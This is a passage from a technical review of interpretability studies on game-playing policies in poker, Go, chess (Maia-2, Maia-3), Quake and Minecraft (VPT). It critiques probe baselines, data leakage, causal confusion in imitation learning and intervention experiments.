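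None of the three labels isolates a belief about the opponents' cards, and Kamel and colleagues leave extracting such beliefs to future work. Their simulated players would allow a direct test, because the program that generates the hands also contains each player's rules for acting. A researcher could use those rules to calculate how each raise or call changes the probabilities of an opponent's possible hands, then probe the policy for those probabilities. The best examples would be pairs of games with the same visible cards but different betting, since only a policy that learns from the betting would match the calculated probabilities in both games.

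## Policies that see the whole board: Go and human-like chess

When a policy receives the whole board, it is worth probing for properties a player would have to work out, such as whether a piece is undefended or which side has the better position. The aim is to find which of these properties are easier to read from the policy's activations than from the board itself, and at which layer.

### Patterns and teachers' words in Go

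Tomlin and colleagues probed two Go policies. One learned by imitation from 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 Elo on an online server. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play and is far stronger.

The labels came from 9,524 full-size games in which volunteer teachers had commented on the moves. One set, generated by simple rules, recorded which of four patterns each position contained: walls, eyes (empty areas that one colour surrounds), cuts (moves that stop two enemy groups from connecting) and ladders (capturing chases that can run across the whole board). A second set recorded which of 30 common Go terms the teacher's comment contained. Tomlin and colleagues fitted a logistic probe for every label at every layer, using ten-fold cross-validation.

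At the best layer for each label, the average AUC for the four patterns was 0.96 in the imitation policy and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. For the 30 terms it was only 0.68 and 0.70. Much of this gap must come from the comments rather than the networks. Teachers often don't mention an obvious wall, and the words "wall", "eye" and "cut" scored only 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64 in the imitation policy, even though the probes detected those three patterns well when a rule supplied the label.

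Some of the high scores for words also have a simple explanation. "Fuseki", which means the opening, scored 0.85, but a probe could predict this word fairly well by counting the stones on the board, which a weighted sum of the raw board can do. "Joseki" (a standard corner sequence, 0.87) and "pincer" (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, 0.91) also come up mostly in the early game. Tomlin and colleagues did find that the terms were easier to predict from the trained imitation policy than from the same architecture with random weights. The p-value of $5.6 \times 10^{-16}$ makes chance an implausible explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

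The scores of the two policies had a correlation of 0.97 across words. This doesn't establish that imitation and self-play lead to nearly the same concepts, because some of the correlation could come from the words themselves. How consistently teachers use a word limits how well anything could predict it, and this limit is the same for both policies. "Up" would score badly and "pincer" well in almost any network that preserves the board. Correlating the trained policies' scores with those of the random network would show how much of the 0.97 is due to the words alone.

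The folds could have inflated the scores as well. There are about 48 comments per game, so if the program assigned positions to folds at random, 99% of test positions would have at least one of their two nearest neighbours in the training data. If it cut an ordered file into ten consecutive blocks, at most nine games would straddle a boundary and there would be almost no leakage. Tomlin and colleagues don't mention keeping games together. AndreHe02 describes converting the games into pairs of boards and comments and running ten folds in *go-probe*, the study's code repository, but gives no step for grouping the pairs by game. Leakage would affect both policies, so it could also raise the correlation between them.

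The comparison between layers is more informative, because all the layers share the same labels and folds. The four patterns were easiest to decode from the early layers, and the teachers' terms from the middle to late ones. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the later layers contain more abstract concepts, like those people put into words. Alternatively, teachers may write about whatever matters for choosing a move, which the later layers are closer to computing. In that case, a late layer may predict the word "atari" (a threat to capture) better because the threat matters in the position, not because the network needs many layers to detect it.

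It is hard to attribute the remaining differences between the policies to how they learned, because their inputs, architectures and strength of play also differ. The imitation policy receives only the stones, sorted by colour and liberties, and a grid for ko, the rule against immediately recreating a position, whereas ELF OpenGo receives some of the game's history. Access to recent moves might explain why "ko" scored higher in ELF OpenGo (0.86 against 0.80). But "atari" also scored higher in ELF OpenGo (0.73 against 0.69), even though the imitation policy receives the liberties directly.

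Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns to decode from the networks, especially from the imitation policy, which often played them wrongly. The lower score and the misplays may be related, but finding them together in a single pair of networks doesn't establish that one caused the other.

### A chess policy with a skill setting

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained the original Maia chess policy as nine separate networks, each on players in a different rating band, so any two differ in all their weights. *Maia-2* replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. A researcher can therefore make a cleaner comparison by keeping the board and the weights fixed and changing only the rating. Karvonen's chess networks, by contrast, had to infer skill from the moves.

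Maia-2 processes a position in three stages:

1. The input is a stack of 18 grids of 8×8 numbers. Twelve mark where each kind of piece stands, and the others give the side to move, castling rights and any pawn that can be captured en passant. When Black is to move, the program mirrors the board, so the network always sees the game from the mover's side.
2. A convolutional network, which computes each square's values from the squares around it, turns the stack into eight new grids. Each of these becomes one token with 1,024 numbers.
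3. Two transformer blocks combine the eight tokens, and a linear policy head turns their average into a score for every move.

The ratings enter only at the third stage. Each of 11 rating categories has a learned vector, $e_a$ for the player to move and $e_o$ for the opponent. The network joins the two and adds a weighted version to the attention queries, the vectors that control how much information each token draws from the others:

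$$Q = Q_{\text{position}} + W\,(e_a \oplus e_o)$$

A change of rating therefore changes how the network combines features of the board, but not the features that reach the transformer.

Maia-2, trained on 169 million online games, chose the human's move 53.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks. Changing the player's rating altered up to 22% of Maia-2's moves, and changing the opponent's altered up to 6%.

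Maia-2's training also went beyond behavioural cloning. Besides the human's move, the network had to predict which moves were legal, which piece the human moved or captured, whether the move gave check, and who won the game. These extra targets make some probe results less surprising. For instance, learning to predict the legal moves directly trains the network on where captures are possible.

Tang and colleagues, who built Maia-2, also probed it in the 2024 paper. They took 500,000 positions and trained linear probes just before and just after the transformer blocks. The probes after the blocks predicted the chess engine Stockfish's evaluation better at higher rating settings. They predicted simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen, about equally well at every setting. The scores of the probes before the blocks did not change with the rating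 setting, because the ratings had not yet entered the network.

They interpret the rising scores as a better grasp of the position at higher ratings. But the network is also trained to predict the winner, which could also explain the rise. The side with the better position usually wins when strong players meet, whereas beginners often blunder away an advantage. An engine-like evaluation is therefore more useful for predicting the winner at high ratings, so the network may represent it more strongly there even if it has little influence on the moves the network chooses.

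### 172 concepts at 11 ratings

Jiao and colleagues returned to Maia-2 with far more concepts. They asked whether the policy represents less about the position when it plays like a beginner, or represents the same things but uses them differently.

They wrote rules for 172 yes-or-no concepts, all computed from the current board without any search:

- **Threats (128).** For each of the 64 squares, one concept is true if the player to move has a piece there with more attackers than defenders. Another is the same for the opponent's pieces.
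- **King and queen safety (4).** An example is whether a player can capture the other side's queen.
- **Tactics (17).** These are forks, where one piece attacks two more valuable ones, and pins, where a piece can't move freely because it shields its own king.
- **Structure (23).** These include connected rooks, pairs of bishops and captures on certain squares.

For each concept, they collected up to 5,000 positions where it was true and the same number where it was false, and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They averaged the tokens after each transformer block and trained a separate linear probe for every combination of concept, block and rating setting. (Averaging doesn't erase locations here as it could in a policy with one token per square, because each Maia-2 token covers the whole board.)

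Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied between ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes also worked at ratings they were not trained on, averaging 95.6% after the first block and 95.4% after the second. Accuracy dropped most between the extremes, with probes trained at the highest rating scoring 93.2% and 92.8% on activations from the lowest.

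These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the low setting loses nothing, because Jiao and colleagues don't report a probe on the raw board or on an untrained network. A probe on the raw board alone could score well on most of the concepts.

Consider the concept "my piece on f6 has more attackers than defenders". In every positive example, the player has a piece on f6. In most negative examples, f6 is empty or holds an opposing piece. A probe that ignores attackers and just answers "yes" whenever the player has a piece on f6 gets all the positives right. If a share $q$ of the negatives also have such a piece, its accuracy on balanced data is

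$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

A player with 11 pieces left occupies 11 of 64 squares, so $q$ averages about 17% and the accuracy about 91%. A reasonable baseline for the 128 threat concepts is therefore about 91%, not the 50% expected from balanced labels. A stricter test would use only positions where the player has a piece on the given square, so the probe would have to distinguish threatened pieces from safe ones.

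The finding still holds, because accuracy stayed at 96% at low ratings, and it should have dropped towards 91% if all information about attackers and defenders had vanished. But the scores could fall by only about five points, not 46. Relative to that range, the drop to 93% when probes move from the highest rating to the lowest is not small, which suggests that the low setting does change how the network represents these concepts.

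The architecture also made a stable result likely, because the same eight tokens enter the transformer's residual stream at every rating, and anything readable at that point will probably stay readable. In the 2024 study, simple facts about the board were already readable there. Probing all 172 concepts before the first block would show whether the transformer contributes anything to the 96%.

Splitting the data by game matters less in this study. Jiao and colleagues split by position and don't mention games. The evaluation file they link to, from the chess site Lichess, lists positions with engine analysis but doesn't identify the games they came from, so they can't be grouped by game. However, the study used at most 10,000 positions per concept from a very large pool, so few are likely to come from the same game, except perhaps for rare concepts. All the rating settings also share one split,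 so leakage could raise the whole curve a little but could hardly flatten it.

The choice of concepts limits the conclusion more. None of the 172 concepts requires looking even one full exchange ahead, and much of what separates strong players from weak ones is seeing what happens next. The measures that varied with rating in the 2024 study were Stockfish's evaluations, and Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out labels of that kind because they wanted exact ones. They acknowledge that planning and long-term judgement remain untested. The two studies are therefore compatible. Maia-2 represents simple threats about equally well at every rating, while something closer to an overall judgement of the position becomes easier to read from the model as the rating rises.

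### Getting strong moves out of a weak setting

Jiao and colleagues then tried to make the low-rated policy play better without giving it new information about the board. They worked with about 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and never switches back. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

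These positions are atypical. In the 2024 paper, Maia-2 switched from a weaker move to the best one in about 22% of positions. Only half of Jiao and colleagues' candidates began with a blunder, so if the two samples are comparable, their results cover roughly one position in nine.

They used two interventions. In one, they retrained only the policy head, a single layer, to choose the best move, with a separate head for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. In the other, they left the policy head unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite part of the second block's activations as a few active features out of 16,384. They then amplified the features most closely associated with a concept by a factor of up to 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

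The table gives the share of positions in which the policy chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | New policy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

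The starting figure of 14.4% reflects how the positions were selected. The lowest band combines two settings, and the selection guarantees that the policy is always wrong at the lower one.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2 still represents these concepts at low ratings but uses them differently. The new policy heads produce the largest numbers, but those numbers are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

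A retrained policy head is a linear probe whose label is the best move. Its success shows only that the best move can be decoded from the activations at a low rating, not that the original policy had computed which move was best. Training the same kind of head on the activations before the transformer, or on those of an untrained network, would show how much of the 82.8% depends on what Maia-2 learned.

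The selection of positions also gave the new heads a shortcut. A position counted towards a concept only if the best move acted on it. For the concept "the opponent's piece on f6 is under-defended", acting on it means capturing that piece. In every training and test position for that head, then, the right answer is a capture on f6. The head computes its scores as

$$\text{scores} = Wz + b$$

where $z$ is the frozen activation vector. Without reading anything new from $z$, training could simply raise the constants in $b$ for all moves that end on f6. Suppose the policy gives its blunder a probability of 0.40 and the capture 0.20. Adding 1 to the capture's score multiplies its odds against the blunder by $e \approx 2.7$, which changes the ratio from 0.5 to about 1.4 and makes the capture the top choice.

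A head that had learned to capture on f6 regardless of the position would pass both checks that Jiao and colleagues ran on the new heads. In the first check, heads trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, but a head that always captures on f6 would do equally well at every rating. In the second, heads trained for one concept did worse on positions selected for other concepts, and from the second band upwards they did worse than the unchanged policy. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the recovered knowledge is specific to the concept, but a head that always captures on f6 would also fail on those positions.

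Two further experiments could settle this question. One would retrain only the constants $b$ and measure how much of the gain remains. The other would test each head on positions where its concept is present but the best move is unrelated to it. For example, a head that uses the position should not favor capturing the piece on f6 when the capture loses the game.

Amplifying features is a better test of use because the policy's own head still chooses the move. The gap between 42.7% and 16.3% shows that the chosen features influence moves far more than random ones do. Amplifying the chosen features also reduced how often the policy ignored the relevant threat, from 93.7% of cases to 48.6%, while amplifying random features reduced it to 83.8%. The accuracy of the earlier probes changed by less than one point on average.

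But this experiment used the same selected positions, and Jiao and colleagues chose how many features to amplify, and how strongly, to maximise the number of best moves on the training positions. A feature that correlates with a threat on f6 may instead encode a tendency to capture there. Amplifying it would then improve the policy's moves in these positions and worsen them elsewhere. Features for a different threat in the same position would be a stricter control than random features.

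### Is the knowledge unused?

The policy head receives no rating and has the same weights at every setting, so in the unmodified network the whole difference between 14.4% and 89.4% must come from the activations that reach it. Something in those activations changes with the rating, though the 172 probes barely detect it. It might be an estimate of how tempting each move is to a player of that strength, or a judgement of the position that none of the concepts covers. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the success of a new head does not show where the original mechanism is.

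Counting only the top move also understates what the low-rated policy has learned. The 2024 paper includes a puzzle with checkmate in one move. Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move is the policy's top choice from 1500 upwards. A top-move count would show only a change from failure to success, missing the considerable probability the policy already gave the mating move at 1100.

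Imitation learning should produce this result. If about a fifth of weak players find a mate, the policy has to detect the mate to predict their moves, so detecting it lowers the loss at every rating. The policy probably uses most of these concepts at every setting but gives them less influence on the move when it imitates weaker players, so "unused" is too strong a word for them. This fits the cautious version of Jiao and colleagues' conclusion.

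### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Maia-3, the successor to *Maia-2*, allows a closer look at where the rating takes effect. The *Maia-2* code page now recommends it for new projects, and *Matilda* (2026), which studies chess search guided by human moves, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3's architecture, a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. Researchers could run similar experiments in Go with KataGo's human-imitation network, which predicts moves for a given strength and era.

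Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, eight layers and 16 attention heads per layer. Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000 - k}{5000}$$

Raising the rating therefore moves the network's input along a straight line while all the weights stay fixed.

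Litman removed the output of one attention head at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. If $m_l$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $l$, the average depth of the heads that matter for the move is

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, with 500 positions for each of four forking pieces. To hold the move constant, Litman kept only positions in which the fork was the policy's top move at every rating. From a rating of 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It rose at each of the 18 steps in rating for all four pieces.

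Like forks, quiet moves that attack nothing depended on deeper layers at higher ratings, and so did outright blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. The blunders are a useful control because the policy becomes less likely to play them as the rating rises, so their depth should not have increased if depth only reflected the policy's confidence in a move. In a separate measurement that did not involve removing heads, the score of a fork also approached its final value later in the network at higher ratings.

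An increase in average depth does not require any computation to move. Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 at every rating, while the effect of a head in layer 5 grows from 0.2 to 0.8. The average depth goes from

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.2}{0.8} = 2.75 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8}{1.4} \approx 3.71$$

although the head in layer 2 does exactly what it did before. Litman found something close to this. One head in the third of the eight layers had a roughly constant effect on forks at every rating. For knight forks, the effects of two heads in later layers grew four to eight times, and at 2500 these two accounted for 30% of the total. One of them attends to squares a knight's move apart, most strongly between a valuable piece and the squares from which a knight would fork it.

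Litman compares the shift to the finding that human players plan further ahead as they improve. The comparison is loose, because a layer does not correspond to a move of lookahead. In Litman's chess puzzle data, the solution to a mate in three shifted no further than the solution to a mate in one, relative to the best other move in the same position. The kind of move mattered more than the length of the plan, and moves similar to knight forks shifted most.

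These results make it unlikely that a high rating only changes how the last layer weighs a fixed set of facts, at least in Maia-3. The later heads contribute more at high ratings, and they may be computing things that the network hardly computes at low ratings. That would be a difference in what the policy represents. Jiao and colleagues found no such difference for their static concepts in Maia-2, but Maia-2 and Maia-3 are different networks. Measuring a head's effect also doesn't show what information it adds. A head could matter more at 2500 because it detects a fork that the network misses at 700, or because it gives more weight to a fork that the network detects at both ratings.

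Probes could help to separate these explanations. A linear probe on Maia-3's later layers could be trained to predict whether the player to move has a knight move that forks the king and queen. A rules library can compute this label, but it requires looking one move ahead. The positions would need to have the same pieces near each other whether or not a fork exists. If the probe were much more accurate at a rating of 2500 than at 700, that would favour a difference in what the network detects. If it were equally accurate at both ratings, the extra effect of the later heads would more likely come from how much weight the network gives to what it detects.

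## Policies that see the screen: Minecraft, shooters and other video games

A chess policy receives the position of every piece, but a policy that plays from the screen has to infer even its own position. An enemy 40 pixels tall may be a small one nearby or a large one far away, so the policy has to recognise the type of enemy to estimate its distance. Much of the game is also off screen, since a shooter with a 90° horizontal field of view shows only a quarter of the directions around the player. A single frame doesn't show speed either, so developers often give the policy several frames, its own recent actions, or both.

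Players hold keys down for many frames at a time, so the last action is an excellent guess at the next one. A policy that receives the last action as input can therefore predict human play well without responding to most of what is on the screen.

### Copying the last action

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem. An imitation policy can base its actions on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of causing it. Their example is a car with a brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so a policy can learn to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, the light stays off, because only braking turns it on.

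They reproduced the effect in Atari games by drawing a symbol for the previous action on the screen. In Pong, the policy trained with the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier study of driving in Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but when driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

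Hiding the previous action doesn't always prevent copying, because a policy may be able to infer that action from two consecutive frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light changes and then accelerates. A policy that infers the last action and repeats it is wrong at only one step, but it never drives off.

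To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. They did this for six simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid, whose imitators received two consecutive observations. In all six, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On the humanoid, the network's mean squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. The more predictable an imitator was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. This test needs only recorded actions, so a researcher can run it on a game policy before training any probes.

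Yue and colleagues ran into the same problem with Pixels2Play. Their policy did well on recorded data but played poorly until they masked its past actions. But masking also removes useful information. In Need for Speed, a player may shift into gear at any point during the countdown to a race, and a policy without access to its earlier actions can't learn how the probability of shifting rises over time. A later version of Pixels2Play trains on past actions. According to Malyshau, its training data also includes a small share of recordings in which people correct the policy's mistakes.

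Malyshau tested action history in Cortex, the Quake policy, by adding the previously held keys to its input and hiding them half the time during training to discourage the policy from copying them. Over 20 episodes, median progress was 5.5 landmarks with the history and 5 without it. The version with the history got at least one kill in 17 episodes, compared with 19 without it, and died in 16, compared with 15. These differences are too small to show that either version is better.

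Other changes to Cortex also improved its predictions of human play without clearly improving how well it played. In the table, F1 measures how well Cortex predicted which keys people were pressing in the held-out recordings. Progress gives the number of the furthest landmark, from 0 to 14, that Cortex reached in each of four episodes.

| Version of Cortex | F1 on recordings | Progress in play |
|---|---|---|
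| Standard | 0.588 | 6, 4, 4, 7 |
| Eight frames instead of four | 0.597 | 2, 4, 4, 7 |
| Four passes over the same training data | 0.600 | 1, 4, 6, 7 |
| Four times as many training examples | 0.598 | 4, 5, 4, 2 |

Four episodes are too few to show that any of these changes made play worse. A comparison with 40 episodes per version gave mixed results. When Cortex received all 1,000 image patches per frame instead of 40, deaths fell from 33 to 17 and kills rose from 60 to 77, but the number of episodes in which the agent got past the gate near the start fell from 40 to 35.

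A policy can also play better without predicting human play better, for a reason unrelated to copying. *Faynt* (2026) describes a family of policies for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, trained on about 840,000 human replays. A small version, trained further with increasing emphasis on wins by higher-ranked players, scored 69.7% in a set of test games, compared with 45.4% for a larger version without this training. The small version's loss on held-out human play was slightly higher, which is unsurprising for a policy that has shifted towards stronger players.

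### What probes would show in a policy that copies

Suppose a Quake player holds the attack key in 20% of frames and presses or releases it in 5% of them, or once every two seconds at Cortex's ten decisions per second. A policy that knows only the 20% average has a loss of 0.50 for this key. If it also knows whether the key was down in the previous frame, its loss falls to 0.19. Nothing else on the screen can reduce the loss by more than what remains:

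$$I(a_t; \text{enemy} \mid a_{t-1}) \le H(a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \approx 0.19$$

Copying therefore achieves 63% of the possible improvement before the policy has used any information about enemies.

A probe for the last action can mislead as a test for copying. If a policy's activations contained only the player's next action, the policy would not be copying the last one. But the two actions are the same in 95% of frames, so a probe could still read the last action from those activations with 95% accuracy.

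A probe for enemies can also mislead. Suppose an enemy is in view in 20% of frames, and the attack key was down in the previous frame for 80% of those frames and 5% of the others. A probe that predicts "enemy" whenever the key was down is right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for always predicting "no enemy". Its recovery is 0.6 and its balanced accuracy is 0.875, even though the activations contain no information about the enemy beyond whether the key was down.

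Looking at particular subsets of frames separates the two policies much better:

| Probe | Activations contain only the last action | Activations contain only the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Last action, all frames | 100% | 95% |
| Last action, only frames where the key changes | 100% | 0% |
| Enemy in view, all frames | 92% | About 92% |
| Enemy in view, among frames with the same last action | Chance | Above chance |

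(The second row assumes that the researcher trained the probe on all frames. The 92% for the second policy assumes that the next action is as closely related to enemies as the last one.)

To counter copying, Wen and colleagues trained a policy alongside a second network that predicted the last action from the policy's internal features and the correct next action. They penalised the policy when the second network succeeded, which discourages the policy from keeping information about the last action that the next action doesn't already provide. This improved performance across their tasks. A researcher could use the same idea for measurement by giving a probe the next action and testing how much the activations improve its prediction of the last one. In the example, the probe's accuracy would rise from 95% to 100% for the first policy and stay at 95% for the second.

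Real activations contain much more than one action. In Cortex, information about an enemy may come from the frozen image network and stay readable in every layer, even if the policy only repeats its last action. If a probe detects enemies well among frames with the same last action, it isn't just relying on the attack key, but the policy could still be copying. To test this, a researcher could load a saved game twice, once with an enemy in view and once without, making sure the attack key was not pressed beforehand either time. If the policy responds to enemies, its probability of attacking should differ between the two.

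It is unclear how easily Cortex could infer its last action from the frames. Malyshau tried to train a network to estimate the player's movement from DINOv3's features for two frames, and it mostly predicted that the player was standing still. The training labels were noisy, so the features may still contain the information. Training a probe for the last action on Cortex's own layers would be a more direct test.

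### Six seconds of memory in Minecraft

VPT, a Minecraft agent from OpenAI, is the screen-based imitator that researchers have examined most closely. It has 250 million parameters and learned from 70,000 hours of human play, mostly online videos for which another network had estimated the key presses. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the version discussed here to make a diamond pickaxe, so its behaviour can't be attributed to imitation alone.

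*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined how VPT keeps track of a task that takes three to ten minutes when its attention covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The researchers mapped how strongly each of VPT's 64 attention heads drew on each of those frames. Together, the heads always covered the last three or four frames, along with some older ones that showed a notable event, such as the destruction of a block or a message that the player had made a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that the recent frames describe what is happening now and the older ones identify the current stage of the task, but they call this speculative.

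An attention map shows which frames a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them. One head in VPT attended to every fourth frame, even when the researchers showed the model the same frame 1,000 times. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on changes on the screen, such as an event that recurs in the game.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence that VPT uses its memory. When they reset its memory at every step, VPT barely managed to chop a single log and could not craft anything. In another test, they replaced 128 frames with plain red while VPT was looking at a tree. Its probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, but its camera movements took much longer to recover. This makes sense if a visible tree is enough to trigger an attack, while the choice of where to look next depends more on what happened before.

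Labelled probes could test the explanation about stages of the task. The label could be the last item the player crafted, and the test could use only moments when the inventory was closed and the player had crafted that item more than 6.4 seconds earlier. The item bar at the bottom of the screen would still reveal some items, so the researcher would also need a probe on the current frame alone.

*Mining the Diamond Miner*, an earlier study of VPT, found an attention head linked to attacking, but removing its output barely affected the agent's performance. Jucys and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They replayed a 300-frame recording and, at every frame, removed each of 8,192 attention outputs in turn. The removals changed the probability of attacking only when VPT was uncertain, and had almost no effect when that probability was near 0% or 100%. Anyone testing a probe's direction by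 editing VPT's activations should therefore include frames in which the agent is undecided, because a null result from confident frames alone would reveal little.

### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues also placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and held him there with invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 blows. The researchers concluded that VPT mistook him for a tree trunk.

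The behaviour fits that explanation, but without labelled probes it remains unclear what VPT represented. The network may fail to distinguish the villager from a trunk, or it may represent him as a villager while the leaves and the brown shape still trigger the attack. A researcher could train one probe to detect villagers and another to detect trunks in ordinary scenes, where the game supplies both labels, and then apply both probes to the villager under the leaves. If the villager probe still detected him during the attack, mistaken identity would be a poor explanation. If only the trunk probe gave a positive result, mistaken identity would be a much more convincing explanation, provided that the probe wasn't just detecting leaves or an imminent attack. To rule that out, the training scenes should include trunks that VPT ignores and leaves without a trunk.

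The researchers also tried blocking every attack unless VPT gave it a probability above 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and still made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck trying to dig through grass.

*STEVE-1* (2023), a version of VPT trained to follow instructions, makes related errors. When its instruction is a video of someone punching a cow, it may punch whatever animal is nearest. A probe could help explain this too, by testing whether the network distinguishes a cow from a pig when it attacks the wrong animal.

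Results from one agent may not hold for another. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a collection released in 2026, contains 140 versions of VPT fine-tuned with the STEVE-1 procedure and the same settings, varying only the randomness in training. The agents were similarly capable at ordinary tasks, but in one setting, one killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Some runs differed at the start by only a single bit in one weight, and the resulting agents' behavior varied almost as much as that of agents trained with entirely different random choices.

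Several attention heads kept the roles they had in VPT, but how strongly they attended to the same important frame varied considerably between agents. These findings come from comparing attention and behaviour, not from labelled probes. The 140 agents would be well suited to a probing study, because a researcher could test whether agents that kill fewer villagers also distinguish villagers from trunks more clearly. A correlation across all 140 would be much more informative than a probe score from one agent.

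### Judging representations by play

No published study appears to use labelled probes on an imitation-learned policy that plays Minecraft, Counter-Strike or Melee from the screen. Probing Faynt would not fill this gap, because it receives Melee's game state directly instead of the screen. For Doom, Trivedi and colleagues trained probes on image networks that learned without imitating players.

Studies of screen-based imitators usually assess internal representations by how well the policy plays. *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (Schäfer, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares 22 image networks to find which retain the information needed for good decisions. The agents played Minecraft, Counter-Strike and Minecraft Dungeons, and were scored on measures such as how often they chopped a tree within a minute or how many enemies they shot. DINOv2, the predecessor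 of the network in Cortex, was among the best ready-made networks in all three games. This helps in choosing an image network, but it doesn't show which facts about the game DINOv2 preserved and the others lost.

Sony researchers tried to improve the representation directly. Celemin, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Representations in Video Game Agents with Supervised Contrastive Imitation Learning*, added a second loss that draws together the representations of screens on which the player took similar actions and pushes the others apart. For screen $i$, with a representation $e_i$ scaled to length 1, the loss is

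$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(e_i \cdot e_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j \ne i}\exp(e_i \cdot e_j/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other screens in the training batch with the same action, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar screens from dissimilar ones. Joystick movements are continuous, so the researchers divided each axis into bins and counted two movements as the same if they fell into the same bins.

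They measured the effect in three ways:

- **Play.** In the shooter Returnal, agents trained with the extra loss finished the first phase of a boss fight in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 7.5% without it. They also completed sections of the platform game Astro Bot more often. In the Atari games, the average improvement was 33% for Ms. Pac-Man, 27% for Montezuma's Revenge and 3% for Space Invaders, although it varied considerably between training runs.
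- **Prediction error.** The agents predicted held-out joystick movements more accurately.
- **Plots of the representations.** In Ms. Pac-Man, the representations were more clearly structured by action.

None of these is a labelled probe. The plots mainly confirm that the loss worked as designed, and a policy could play better with a representation that contains less information about the game. If a player runs left in one situation to escape a ghost and in another to reach a pellet, the extra loss makes the representations of the two situations more similar. A probe for the ghost's position might then do worse on the better policy. Researchers could easily test this in Ms. Pac-Man, because the ghosts' coordinates are available from the console's memory.

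### Networks that predict the game

Zhang comes closest to a full probing study of networks that process game screens, combining labels from console memory, linear and nonlinear probes, three baselines and interventions. But it probes IRIS and DIAMOND, which are world models that predict the next frame and do not imitate players. A world model has to draw the ball in the right place, whereas an imitator needs the ball's position only to predict the player's actions. A good probe score on IRIS therefore doesn't show that an imitator of Breakout players would track the ball.

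Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and probed every layer. The $R^2$ of 0.85 mentioned earlier, for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, came from IRIS, where the vertical position scored 0.58. IRIS first compresses each frame into 16 tokens, and a probe at that stage already scored 0.83 for the horizontal position, so the main part of the network, a ten-layer transformer, added only 0.02. Zhang notes that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer contributes, such as information about movement. In Pong, where the screen is simpler, linear probes on both networks reached at least 0.97 for one of the ball's coordinates.

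Two details weaken the comparison with the baselines. Probes on untrained networks scored about −1.2 for all four variables, including paddle position, which a probe can read almost perfectly from raw pixels. The overfitting described earlier may explain these scores, so they are weak evidence of how much training contributed. Zhang also used five-fold cross-validation without saying whether frames from the same episode stayed in the same fold.

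In the interventions, Zhang pushed IRIS's activations along a probe's direction by increasing amounts. The size of the push correlated with the change in the network's predictions at 0.96 or higher, which Zhang takes as evidence that the network uses the feature. However, larger pushes in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the study doesn't compare the probe's direction with random ones. It also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the position the edit implied. Checking the ball's position would be a good test for a world model, because the researcher can look for the ball in the predicted frame.

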